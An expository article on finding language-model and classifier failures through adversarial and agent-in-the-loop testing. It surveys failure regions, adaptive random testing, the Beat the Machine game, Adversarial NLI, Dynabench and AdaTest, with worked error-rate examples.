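# Agent-in-the-Loop Testing of Language Models: People and AI Models as Searchers for Failures

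## What a failure region is and why ordinary test sets miss it

Agent-in-the-loop testing is a method for finding an AI model's weak areas before people come to rely on it. A tester, either a person or a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text), invents inputs that the model being tested, called the target model, is likely to get wrong. The tester uses the target model's response to each input to choose the next one. Developers can then retrain the target model on the failures and search again. Researchers first used the method on classifiers, which label text as, for example, "positive" or "negative", and now also use it on the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents.

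The more common way to test a model is to run it on a sample of inputs and report the share it gets right. If the sample resembles real use, this gives a good estimate of how often the model fails, but it is a poor way to find out where. With an error rate of 2%, the mistakes could be spread thinly across everything people ask, or concentrated in a small group of similar requests on which nearly half the answers are wrong.

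### The loop and its terms

Take the sentence "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran sentences of this pattern through three commercial sentiment classifiers, sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A correct label would be positive or neutral. The classifiers got between 90% and 100% of the sentences wrong. A tester who stumbles on one such mistake could work through the whole loop like this:

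1. Propose an input, here a sentence whose last words reverse its meaning.
2. Run the target model on it and record the output.
3. Confirm the failure. Someone has to check that the output really is wrong and that the input has a clear right answer. This can be a second person, a comparison with a reference answer, or a judge, meaning a language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure.
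4. Generalise. The tester guesses what caused the mistake (perhaps the model gives too little weight to a negation at the end) and writes more inputs with the same feature.
5. Retrain the target model on synthetic examples, which are training examples that a tester wrote, as opposed to ones that came from real use.
6. Retest, with a new search for failures. Running the old sentences again would not be enough, since the model may have learned only those.

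Many projects stop after the fourth step, and the division of labour between people and models varies. In AdaTest, for example, a language model suggests tests and a person selects among them.

A failure case is a single input with a confirmed wrong or unwanted output. A failure region is a set of similar inputs, such as reviews with a late negation, on which the target model fails much more often than it does overall. A failure mode is a description of the shared error that explains a group of failure cases. In *PROBELLM*, a paper on automated failure search, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist that a mode should capture how the model fails and not merely what the input is about. Regions and modes need not correspond one to one. Questions about tax law, for example, might form one region with two unrelated modes, such as bad arithmetic and outdated rules.

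When a language model fails, it sometimes reports low confidence, which warns that its prediction may be wrong. A high-confidence error, meaning a wrong prediction made with confidence above a set threshold, gives no such warning. The literature calls this kind of error an "unknown unknown", and a failure region made up of such errors is a blind spot. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) attributes blind spots to biases in the training data.

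### Failing inputs cluster in ordinary software

The idea of a failure region is older than language models. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces it to software studies from 1980 onwards, which independently reported that the inputs that make a program fail tend to be next to each other.

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, looked at this directly in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Bishop started from an input that triggered a known defect, varied the input values two at a time, and plotted which neighbouring inputs also failed. All 30 defects filled contiguous regions. This is roughly what one would expect from the way programmers make mistakes: a boundary in the wrong place or a wrong value in a table spoils a whole range of neighbouring inputs. One defect caused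 a failure only about once in 10,000 random inputs, yet it filled a large part of some of the plots, because it depended on just one or two of the input variables. Once those had the wrong values, nothing else mattered. (Bishop concedes that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the defects were large ones, caught during development.)

If failures cluster, a tester can find one sooner by spreading tests out. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives the example of a program that takes two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 10, and checks whether x + y > 3 when it should check whether x + y > 4. The failing inputs form a diagonal strip, 3 < x + y ≤ 4, that covers 3.5% of the square. If the program passes on (2.2, 2.2), a test at (2.1, 2.1) is nearly wasted because the two points are so close. Adaptive random testing therefore draws several random candidates (ten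 in the paper's experiments) and runs the one farthest from its nearest passed test. On 12 small numerical programs with planted errors, it needed between 1% and 52% fewer tests than plain random testing to reach the first failure.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion test cases on 3,727 programs with artificial faults and found the method highly inefficient once they counted the time spent calculating distances. They also criticized earlier case studies for using unreasonably high failure rates. The objection about time is probably weaker for language models, since running the model and checking its answer usually takes far longer than calculating a distance.

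A bigger problem for text is knowing what "near" means. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that, by common measures, "2019-01-31" is closer to the invalid date "2019-01-3X" than to the valid date "1998-12-24", though only the invalid date is likely to make a program fail. Texts with similar meanings can also differ widely in how often they cause failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 rewrites of harmful queries, in which rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So a failure region in a language model is better thought of as a set of inputs with a raised failure rate than as one where every input fails, and two sentences that look alike to a person may not belong to the same region.

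Spreading tests out still helps somewhat. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried this on 46 prompt templates, using a distance based on how well two texts compress together. Their measure of how early failures turn up improved by about 7% on average, but on some tasks the method did worse than random choice. They also tried measuring distance only from inputs the model had passed, so that the search could stay close to earlier failures. Several similar failures let a developer see a pattern that a single failure may not reveal. This change added about 1% on average for the compression distance.

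### A region with 0.5% of the inputs

Suppose that late-negation sentences make up 0.5% of what users send to some classifier, and that it gets 40% of them wrong. On everything else it is wrong 2% of the time. The overall error rate is then 0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.02, or about 2.2%. A random test set of 1,000 inputs would look roughly like this:

| | Share of real inputs | Failure rate | Expected inputs in 1,000 | Expected failures in 1,000 |
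|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-negation region | 0.5% | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| Everything else | 99.5% | 2% | 995 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | 2.2% | 1,000 | 22 |

The developer sees 22 mistakes and has little reason to notice that two of them involve a late negation. About one test set in seven would contain no failures from the region. Even a developer who already suspected the region would learn little, since two failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%.

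A tester who suspects the region exists and writes 100 inputs in it will find about 40 failures to study, enough to estimate the region's failure rate at between 30% and 50%. The developer would need to label about 20,000 randomly sampled inputs to collect 40 such failures.

### Why 40% is not the rate users will meet

Out of a million real user inputs, about 5,000 fall in the late-negation region and 2,000 of those fail, so a user meets this problem once in 500 inputs. The other 995,000 inputs produce about 19,900 failures. If retraining brought the region's failure rate down to 2%, the overall error rate would fall only from 2.2% to 2.0%.

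Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) worked out this distinction for conventional software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. They call the distribution of inputs in real use the operational profile. A region's failure rate is the chance that an input from that profile falls in the region, and its detection rate is the chance that a tester's input does. The regions in the paper contain only failing inputs, so in the example the failure rate is 0.2% and the detection rate is 40%. Unless testers sample inputs from real use, the frequency of failures they see "bears no necessary relation" to the frequency in operation.

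Their analysis also makes the case for searching. If q is the failure rate, d is the detection rate, and a single observed failure leads to a fix that removes the whole region, then the average failure probability remaining after T tests is $q(1-d)^T$ for a searching tester and $q(1-q)^T$ for random sampling. With the numbers above, ten targeted tests reduce the failure probability from 0.2% to about 0.001%, while ten random ones reduce it only to 0.196%. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the fix. A programmer can sometimes correct x + y > 3 in one edit, but retraining a language model on 40 synthetic examples may repair the region, repair only those 40 sentences, or damage something else, so the model has to be retested to find out which happened.

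A tester can also misjudge which of several failure regions matters most. Suppose one region holds a single input in 100,000, and the model fails on 90% of the inputs in it. A tester working there finds 90 failures per 100 inputs and will naturally think this region is worse than the late negations. But in a million real inputs it causes nine failures, while the late negations cause 2,000. Frankl and colleagues warn that this kind of testing can use up repair effort on failures that hardly ever occur in operation. However, they count only how often failures occur, not how severe they are. If those nine failures were instructions for making a weapon, the tester would be right to put that region first.

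The 40% also depends on the tester because it is an average over the sentences this tester chose to write. A tester who gets better at writing hard sentences will report a higher number for the same model. The same is true of nearly every "success rate" in work on searching testers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that in red teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its faults, finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs.

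Estimating the failure rate users will encounter requires the operational profile, which is hard to get for a general-purpose model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 80% of their questions from the easier set would see about 84% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 62%.

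One remedy is to replay real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content, simulated use predicted GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior more accurately than deliberately challenging prompts did. This is decent evidence that rates from challenging prompts are misleading, though the simulation did no better overall than a naive forecast based on the previous rate. Sampling real use can also miss rare failures that later turn up in deployment, because a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than any evaluation does (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

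### Three alternatives to a searching tester

Held-out accuracy is the standard measure. Developers set aside part of their collected data before training and score the model on it afterwards. The trouble, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, is that the held-out part often has the same gaps and biases as the training part, and that a single score gives no hint of what to fix. They tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the held-out movie reviews containing a negation. On sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74% of the time and RoBERTa 30%. The held-out data did contain negation, just not enough of the kind that breaks the models. (These are failure rates on made-up sentences, of course, and the caution about the 40% applies to them as well.)

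Their own proposal, CheckList, is a structured list of behavioural tests. The tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities such as vocabulary, negation, robustness to typos, and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
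- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Templates with blanks then turn one idea into hundreds of test cases.

In a user study, 18 people with experience in language technology spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools. The unaided group wrote an average of 5.8 tests each and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as at least worth fixing. The group with only the list averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 bugs, and the group with both averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs. Most of the gain in bugs seems to have come from the list, a page of suggestions about where to look. With six people per group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be noise.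 CheckList also helped the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial classifiers. They spent about five hours with it and found many bugs they had not known about, even though the product had already been through many rounds of customer complaints and fixes.

Those sessions were a kind of search in which people invented inputs that no dataset contained. But the resulting list of tests stays the same while the model changes, and passing every test shows only that the model has no failures of the kinds people thought of when they wrote the list.

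Algorithms that group errors in existing data don't need this foresight, but the data limit how fine the groups can be. *FailureScope* (2026) sorts test tasks into clusters and estimates a failure rate for each, which takes at least three tasks per cluster to be reliable. A random test set of 1,000 contains five late-negation sentences on average, and about one set in eight would contain fewer than three. Repair has the same limit. Lippmann and colleagues note that correcting the labels of errors already found and retraining on them can fix only the blind spots that correspond to data someone has already seen.

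A searching tester can write inputs that no dataset contains, choosing each one based on the target model's earlier mistakes. After the model fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the tester can try the same reversal in a question, in a longer review, or with a sarcastic ending, and then follow whichever variant fails most. However, an invented input doesn't come with a trustworthy answer. Huang and colleagues warn in the PROBELLM paper that ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers in automated searches can pass for genuine failures, in which case some of the tester's 40 finds would be the tester's own mistakes.

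## Crowd workers paid to fool a model: Beat the Machine and Adversarial NLI

The simplest guard against a tester's mistakes is to have another person check each reported failure. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game with cash prizes that included this check. The game targeted two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, of the kind used to keep advertisements off offensive web pages. Customers complain when a bank misses a fraud, but usually nobody tells an advertising firm that its classifier has passed a racist page as harmless. Missed pages are also rare. If hate speech makes up 0.1% of the web and the classifier labels 95% of each class correctly, 20,000 random pages will contain about one hateful page that the classifier missed and about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

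Checking the pages on which the classifier is least confident finds errors faster, but it misses the high-confidence ones. Asking people for more training examples did not solve this problem either. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes paying workers to collect pages on a given topic. After a while, they submitted pages similar to those already collected. The classifier performed very well on held-out pages from that collection but still failed, with high confidence, on kinds of page that nobody had submitted.

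### Fifty cents for a confident mistake

The researchers needed several attempts to get the payment rule right. In the first version, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. Trusted people, recruited separately, decided what each page contained. That took from a few minutes to a few hours, so the workers had no idea whether they were doing well.

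The researchers then began showing players the classifier's verdict immediately, which led to new problems. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, because those were much easier to find than hateful pages that it missed. Some submitted random addresses and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, which let them quickly reject submissions of the unwanted kind.

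The last change tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for an error made with close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made with 75%. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence.

Under this rule, the hundredth error found in a failure region still earns as much as the first. Ipeirotis observes that once people find a hole, such as multilingual pornography, they keep probing it. In the talk, he therefore proposes a further rule that gives the top reward only for confident errors that are also unexpected, and a medium reward for confident errors of a kind the researchers already know about. He also mentions plans to measure how common each new kind of error is on the web and to pay more for the common ones, which would bring the game closer to the failures users actually meet.

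### What the players found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a standard check, in which students inspected a random sample of pages with equal numbers from each band of classifier confidence. For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 27% of the pages players submitted and 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%.

This comparison probably favours the game. Players saw the classifier's label before they submitted a page and could drop pages it had labelled correctly, while every page in the students' sample counted. A percentage of submissions also leaves out the time players spent searching. The researchers concede that the students could have found more errors by sampling more low-confidence pages, though fewer of those errors would have been high-confidence ones.

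The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors players found, the classifier labelled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors in the students' sample were near misses.

The researchers also tested whether the players had found failure regions or just scattered oddities. They trained a new classifier on only the players' finds to separate offensive pages from harmless ones, and it did well on finds they had held back. That would have been very unlikely if the pages had nothing in common. A classifier trained the same way on the students' sample did less well, and neither classifier worked on the other group's pages, which suggests that the players and the students found different failures.

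Repair was another matter. Ipeirotis reports that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without degrading its performance. The benefit was knowing where the classifier was likely to be wrong. (In a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described using the same approach on financial misconduct, with independent analysts inventing cases that nobody has caught yet. The argument for using people there is that a machine-learning system works within the data it has, while people can think of what the data leaves out.)

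### Letting an algorithm choose what people label

Players in Beat the Machine had to decide for themselves where to look for the model's errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm to choose where to look and asks people only for labels. In the paper's example, a classifier is trained on photos in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

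The algorithm starts with existing items that the target model has put in one class, say "cat", with confidence above 0.65. It groups items that have similar features and similar confidence scores. Errors may fill some groups and be absent from others, and the only way to find out is to label items from each group. In the experiments, there were enough labels for 20% of the items.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Exploiting means going back to the machine that has paid best so far, and exploring means trying others in case they pay better. The algorithm first labels one item from each group. After that it picks the group with the highest score, which in simplified form is

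$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of labels spent on that group, and $n$ is the number spent on all groups. The reward is 1 for each high-confidence error, less a small charge for the label. The left-hand term is high for groups that have produced many errors, and the right-hand term is high for groups that the algorithm has hardly tried.

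Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two groups and labels cost nothing. The algorithm has labelled 20 white dogs, 10 of which were errors, and 4 white cats, none of which were. The dogs score 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 and the cats score 0 + 1.26 = 1.26, so the algorithm labels a cat next, even though no cat has been an error yet. If the next two cats are also correct, the cats' score falls to 1.04 while the dogs' rises to 1.07, and the algorithm returns to labelling dogs. In the full version, older results from a group count for less as the group shrinks, because the algorithm never draws the same item twice and can use up a group's errors.

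On real cat and dog photos, the algorithm requested many labels for groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few for white cats. It did better than choosing items at random, by lowest confidence, or by least similarity to the training data. But in three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the blind spots by removing whole groups from the training data, so these may have been larger and easier to find than the ones in a carefully built classifier. If only one page in several thousand in the pile were an error, labeling most groups would turn up no errors, however the algorithm divided its labels among them.

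It also cannot find a white dog if there are none in the pile. Relabelling known errors, a baseline in Lippmann and colleagues' experiment, has the same limit. By contrast, Beat the Machine's players could bring in any page on the web. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* tries to combine the strengths of both methods. An algorithm learns readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers try to come up with examples that contradict a rule.

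### Adversarial NLI: retrain, then let people try again

Neither project successfully repaired a model and then searched for failures again. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) made retraining and retesting part of the procedure. Its task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

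A writer on Mechanical Turk received a passage and one of three labels, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the target model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probability for each label. The writer could keep trying until the model made a mistake, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. One passage explained that a melee weapon is for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. For the label "contradiction", a writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted "entailment".

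Two other people then labelled the example without the model's help. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a model failure. If they were split, a third person broke the tie, as in the melee weapons example, where one of the first two chose "neutral". The researchers discarded examples on which the writer and the checkers disagreed, and paid a bonus only for mistakes that passed the check.

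At the end of a round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger target model, and had the writers try to fool it using new passages. The training data also included attempts that the model had answered correctly, and nobody had checked those attempts. The test sets contained only confirmed failures.

| Round | Target model | Passages | Training examples | Model disagreed with writer | Confirmed failures | Average tries |
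|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 as well | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 as well | Mixed, including news and fiction | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |
| 3, Wikipedia part | Same as round 3 | Wikipedia | 19,920 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 |

The check confirmed around 62% of the apparent failures in round 1, but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. As the target model improved, a larger share of its apparent mistakes turned out to be doubtful or the writer's own error. Without the check, the later models' failure rates would have looked about twice as high.

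### How much the retraining repaired

The drop from 18.3% to 8.1% may not be due to retraining alone, because the researchers also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa and added another dataset between those rounds. From round 2 to round 3 they kept the same type of model and added only the 45,460 training examples from round 2, so the fairest comparison is between the Wikipedia passages in those two rounds. On those passages, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 8.1% to 6.9% and the average number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4, which is a real improvement but a small one for that much new data.

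The results on the fixed test sets look better. RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the tests from the three rounds. Adding all the new data raised those scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, and left accuracy on two older NLI datasets (SNLI and MNLI) about the same. Replacing some of the ordinary examples with the writers' examples, while keeping the total constant, produced most of the same gain, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. The improvement also carried over to writers who contributed nothing to the training data. The model scored 49.7% on their test examples, compared with 53.7% on the whole test set.

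Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the hypotheses alone, without the passages. It scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the tests from rounds 2 and 3, almost as high as the full model and above the 33% expected from guessing. Much of the gain on those rounds may therefore come from regularities in how writers phrase their sentences. The researchers instead think the tests were very hard. They argue that the new data cannot be bad, because a model trained only on that data, with the passages, reached about 86% on MNLI.

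Training on the new data helped with some weaknesses more than others. Numbers, dates and ages were involved in 38% of a sample of round 1 failures, and on a separate test of numerical reasoning the new data raised RoBERTa's score from 62.1% to 80.6%. On a test of negation, its score barely changed (61.9% to about 62%). By round 3, only 10% of the sampled failures involved numbers, while wordplay, synonyms and outside knowledge had become more common. Retraining may have fixed the model's handling of numbers, so that the writers had to find other weaknesses. The round 3 passages also came from new sources, however, and stories may contain fewer dates than encyclopedia articles.

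### Dynabench opens the method to other tasks

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public web platform. It began with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment, and hate speech. People had written about 268,000 examples for them, and between 33% and 44% of the examples in each task were confirmed model errors. These rates are not comparable across tasks because the interfaces and target models differed. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, later let people set up a new task by writing a short configuration file. AdaTest was compared with a Dynabench-like interface.

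Some early tasks also changed how people searched. For sentiment, some workers started from a blank page and others edited a sentence from a real review. Perhaps surprisingly, the edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts. The analysts took about half of their entries from the later rounds and changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label. These small edits show more precisely where the model separates hateful text from other text.

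Kiela and colleagues, who created the platform, acknowledged several weaknesses. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for the older NLI datasets, and the price is likely to rise as models get harder to fool. Writers may focus so heavily on a model's latest weakness that the next model loses something learned in an earlier round, so Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping all the old tests. They were also unsure whether the examples would be useful for training in general, rather than only for testing.

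### The case against training on failures

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested that doubt in a controlled experiment. Most earlier evidence compared datasets that different people had written at different times from different texts. In this study, 741 workers wrote questions about the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, and the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and people in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The study cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

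The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the questions were written and selected. For example, if three of a worker's five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the "fooled" set got those three, the "random" set got any three of the five, and the standard set got three questions about the same passage from the group that never saw a model. Each of the three sets built around BERT had about 11,300 training questions.

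These are RoBERTa's scores after training on each of them, as the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
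| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions, which people wrote to fool a model, improved results on other adversarial questions but mostly worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on standard questions rather than adversarial ones, often by more than 10 percentage points.

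The comparison between the "fooled" and "random" sets is, I think, the most useful part of the study for anyone planning a repair.

It separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The confirmed failures usually made a worse training set than a random selection of the same people's attempts, even when the researchers added 23,100 ordinary questions to each set. RoBERTa scored 47.5% on TriviaQA after training on the ordinary questions alone. Adding the confirmed failures lowered the score to 38.8%, while adding the random selection gave 46.7% and adding standard questions gave 48.0%.

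One reason may be that the sets contain different kinds of questions. In samples of equal size, the standard set had 148 questions beginning with "when", the random set had 103, and the fooled set had only 50. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. A model trained only on the failures therefore sees few of the easy, common questions that make up much of ordinary use, so its training data does not match the operational profile.

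### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens over many rounds. To make these affordable, they used only ten passages from old books on Project Gutenberg and a simpler NLI task with two labels. Separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses with no model, with a static model, or with a dynamic model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds, and other workers checked the labels, which left about 7,000 usable examples per group.

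For the final test, the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 new examples about the same ten passages, without interacting with a model. Over the first four rounds, the data from workers with no model gave the best results. After that, its benefit levelled off while the adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic group's data scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data from workers with no model, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on the static group's data scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

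The dynamic group's sentences were longer and more varied, and their wording contained fewer clues to the correct label. A model that saw only the hypotheses correctly guessed 69.7% of the labels in the dynamic group's data, compared with 75.4% in the ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial examples were better value in the long run because further ordinary examples added so little. Some of the advantage was specific to the target model. A different model, ALBERT, scored 85.8% when trained on the dynamic group's examples and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary ones, a reduction in errors of only 16%.

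These results conflict less with the question-answering study than they first seem to. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700. Ordinary data was also ahead in the Wallace study while examples were few. Wallace and colleagues trained on all the examples that passed the label check, including those the model got right, so their data resembles the "random" set more than the "fooled" one. A model that changes every day also gives writers a reason to move on from a weakness once retraining has fixed it.

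The biggest difference is probably in the tests. Wallace and colleagues got their 26% on new sentences about the ten passages that the training data covered. On two outside NLI datasets, none of the three kinds of data made a noticeable difference, even compared with the starting model. Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore repair a model thoroughly within a narrow area, but neither study found that this improved performance on ordinary inputs from elsewhere. That may be enough for a developer who cares only about that area. For a general-purpose model, it is a reason to mix adversarial examples with ordinary ones, as Kiela and colleagues advise. The TriviaQA result suggests also keeping the attempts that failed to fool the model.

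The scores in all these studies are out of date. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and as late as 2021 Kiela and colleagues reported that GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, did barely better than chance on Adversarial NLI. The comparisons between training sets remain more useful than the scores, but the same percentages may not hold for a current model, which starts from far more varied training data.

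More recent work also uses language models to write the examples. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and three language models paraphrase short statements to make a lie-detection classifier change its prediction, with live feedback from the classifier. The study compares how often they succeed, how efficiently, and how they alter the wording. Success at this task would not by itself show that a tester's examples are good for training.

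## AdaTest: a language model suggests tests and a person selects them

The writers in Adversarial NLI had to invent every sentence themselves, which made each example slow and expensive to produce. A language model can write a hundred sentences in the time a person needs for one, but many will be off topic or have a different right answer from the one intended. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) therefore introduces AdaTest, a tool in which the language model GPT-3 writes the inputs and a person decides which ones to keep.

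AdaTest has two loops. In the testing loop, the person and GPT-3 look for failures in a target model. In the debugging loop, a developer retrains the target model on those failures and then runs the testing loop again.

### How the search climbs towards failures

A test in AdaTest is an input together with an expectation about the output. The expectation can be loose. For example, a sentiment classifier must not label "I am a racial minority" as "negative", so the tester doesn't have to choose between "neutral" and "positive". Each test also has a failure score, which in this example is the probability that the classifier assigns to "negative". The search relies on this score to identify the passing tests that came closest to failing.

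One round goes like this:

1. The person opens a topic, such as immigration, in a tree of topics that works like the folders on a computer.
2. AdaTest picks about seven tests from the topic and puts them into a prompt as a plain list.
3. GPT-3 continues the list. AdaTest usually collects between 25 and 150 continuations and runs them all through the target model.
4. AdaTest sorts the new tests by failure score, and the person reads the top few.
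5. The person keeps the valid ones, sometimes sorting them into new subtopics. AdaTest can then use them in the next prompt.

In the second step, AdaTest favours tests with high failure scores and puts the highest last, because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a prompt. This rule alone would keep returning the search to the first strong failure, so AdaTest also adds random noise to the scores, skips tests at random a quarter of the time, and penalises tests that resemble ones already in the prompt. The exploration term in Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm has the same purpose, and kept it from using all its labels on one productive group.

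Ribeiro and Lundberg began one search with CheckList sentences about people's identities that had revealed no failures of this kind. A single round against Microsoft's sentiment classifier produced "I am a racial minority", which the classifier labelled negative. It also produced "I am tired of being silenced", which the person discarded because the negative label was correct. The person then sorted the valid suggestions into two subtopics, race and immigration. The immigration tests were only borderline failures at first, but another round there produced stronger ones, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". Within a few rounds, the search had found failures on sentences as harmless as "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing".

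Another user was testing negated praise. The classifier correctly gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. The language model then suggested "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which scored 0.28. The user accepted it, and a later suggestion about Thai escargot scored 0.6. The classifier then called the suggestion "I didn't think the eggs were very good" positive with a confidence of 0.94. The user only had to recognise which suggestions were valid negative reviews, without having to think of a failing sentence.

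Few people would guess that the classifier treats eggs as worse than pizza. Its failures often depended on tiny differences in wording. It labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral, so a person who writes one sentence per idea may well write only the version that passes. CheckList's templates had covered the same topics, and the classifier had failed only 4% of the tests on one topic and none on another.

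The topics were more useful than the individual failing tests for finding failures in other companies' models. Google's classifier passed every immigration test that Ribeiro and Lundberg had collected, but after one more round of suggestions they found that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" negative. Amazon's classifier passed the enlarged set, and one more round again turned up new failures. A saved list of failures is therefore a good place to start when testing a new model, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model handles the topic well.

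### Five and ten times as many failures per minute

To measure how much AdaTest helps experts, Ribeiro and Lundberg gave ten people with a background in machine learning eight tasks of eight minutes each. The participants tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used here to suggest the next words of a sentence. They used AdaTest for some tasks and CheckList for others, in random order. Each task began with four passing tests on a set topic. The researchers built a web interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and scored tests immediately, so a faster display could not explain the result. With AdaTest, people found about five times as many failures per minute, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

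This is good evidence that GPT-3's suggestions help an expert more than templates do. The study doesn't show how much the expert contributed, because it had no condition in which GPT-3 worked alone.

The second study involved 24 Americans with no background in programming or data science, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective API, a content-moderation model, would label toxic. For each topic, they first spent five minutes typing their own sentences in a version of the Dynabench interface that updated the prediction at every keystroke. They then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

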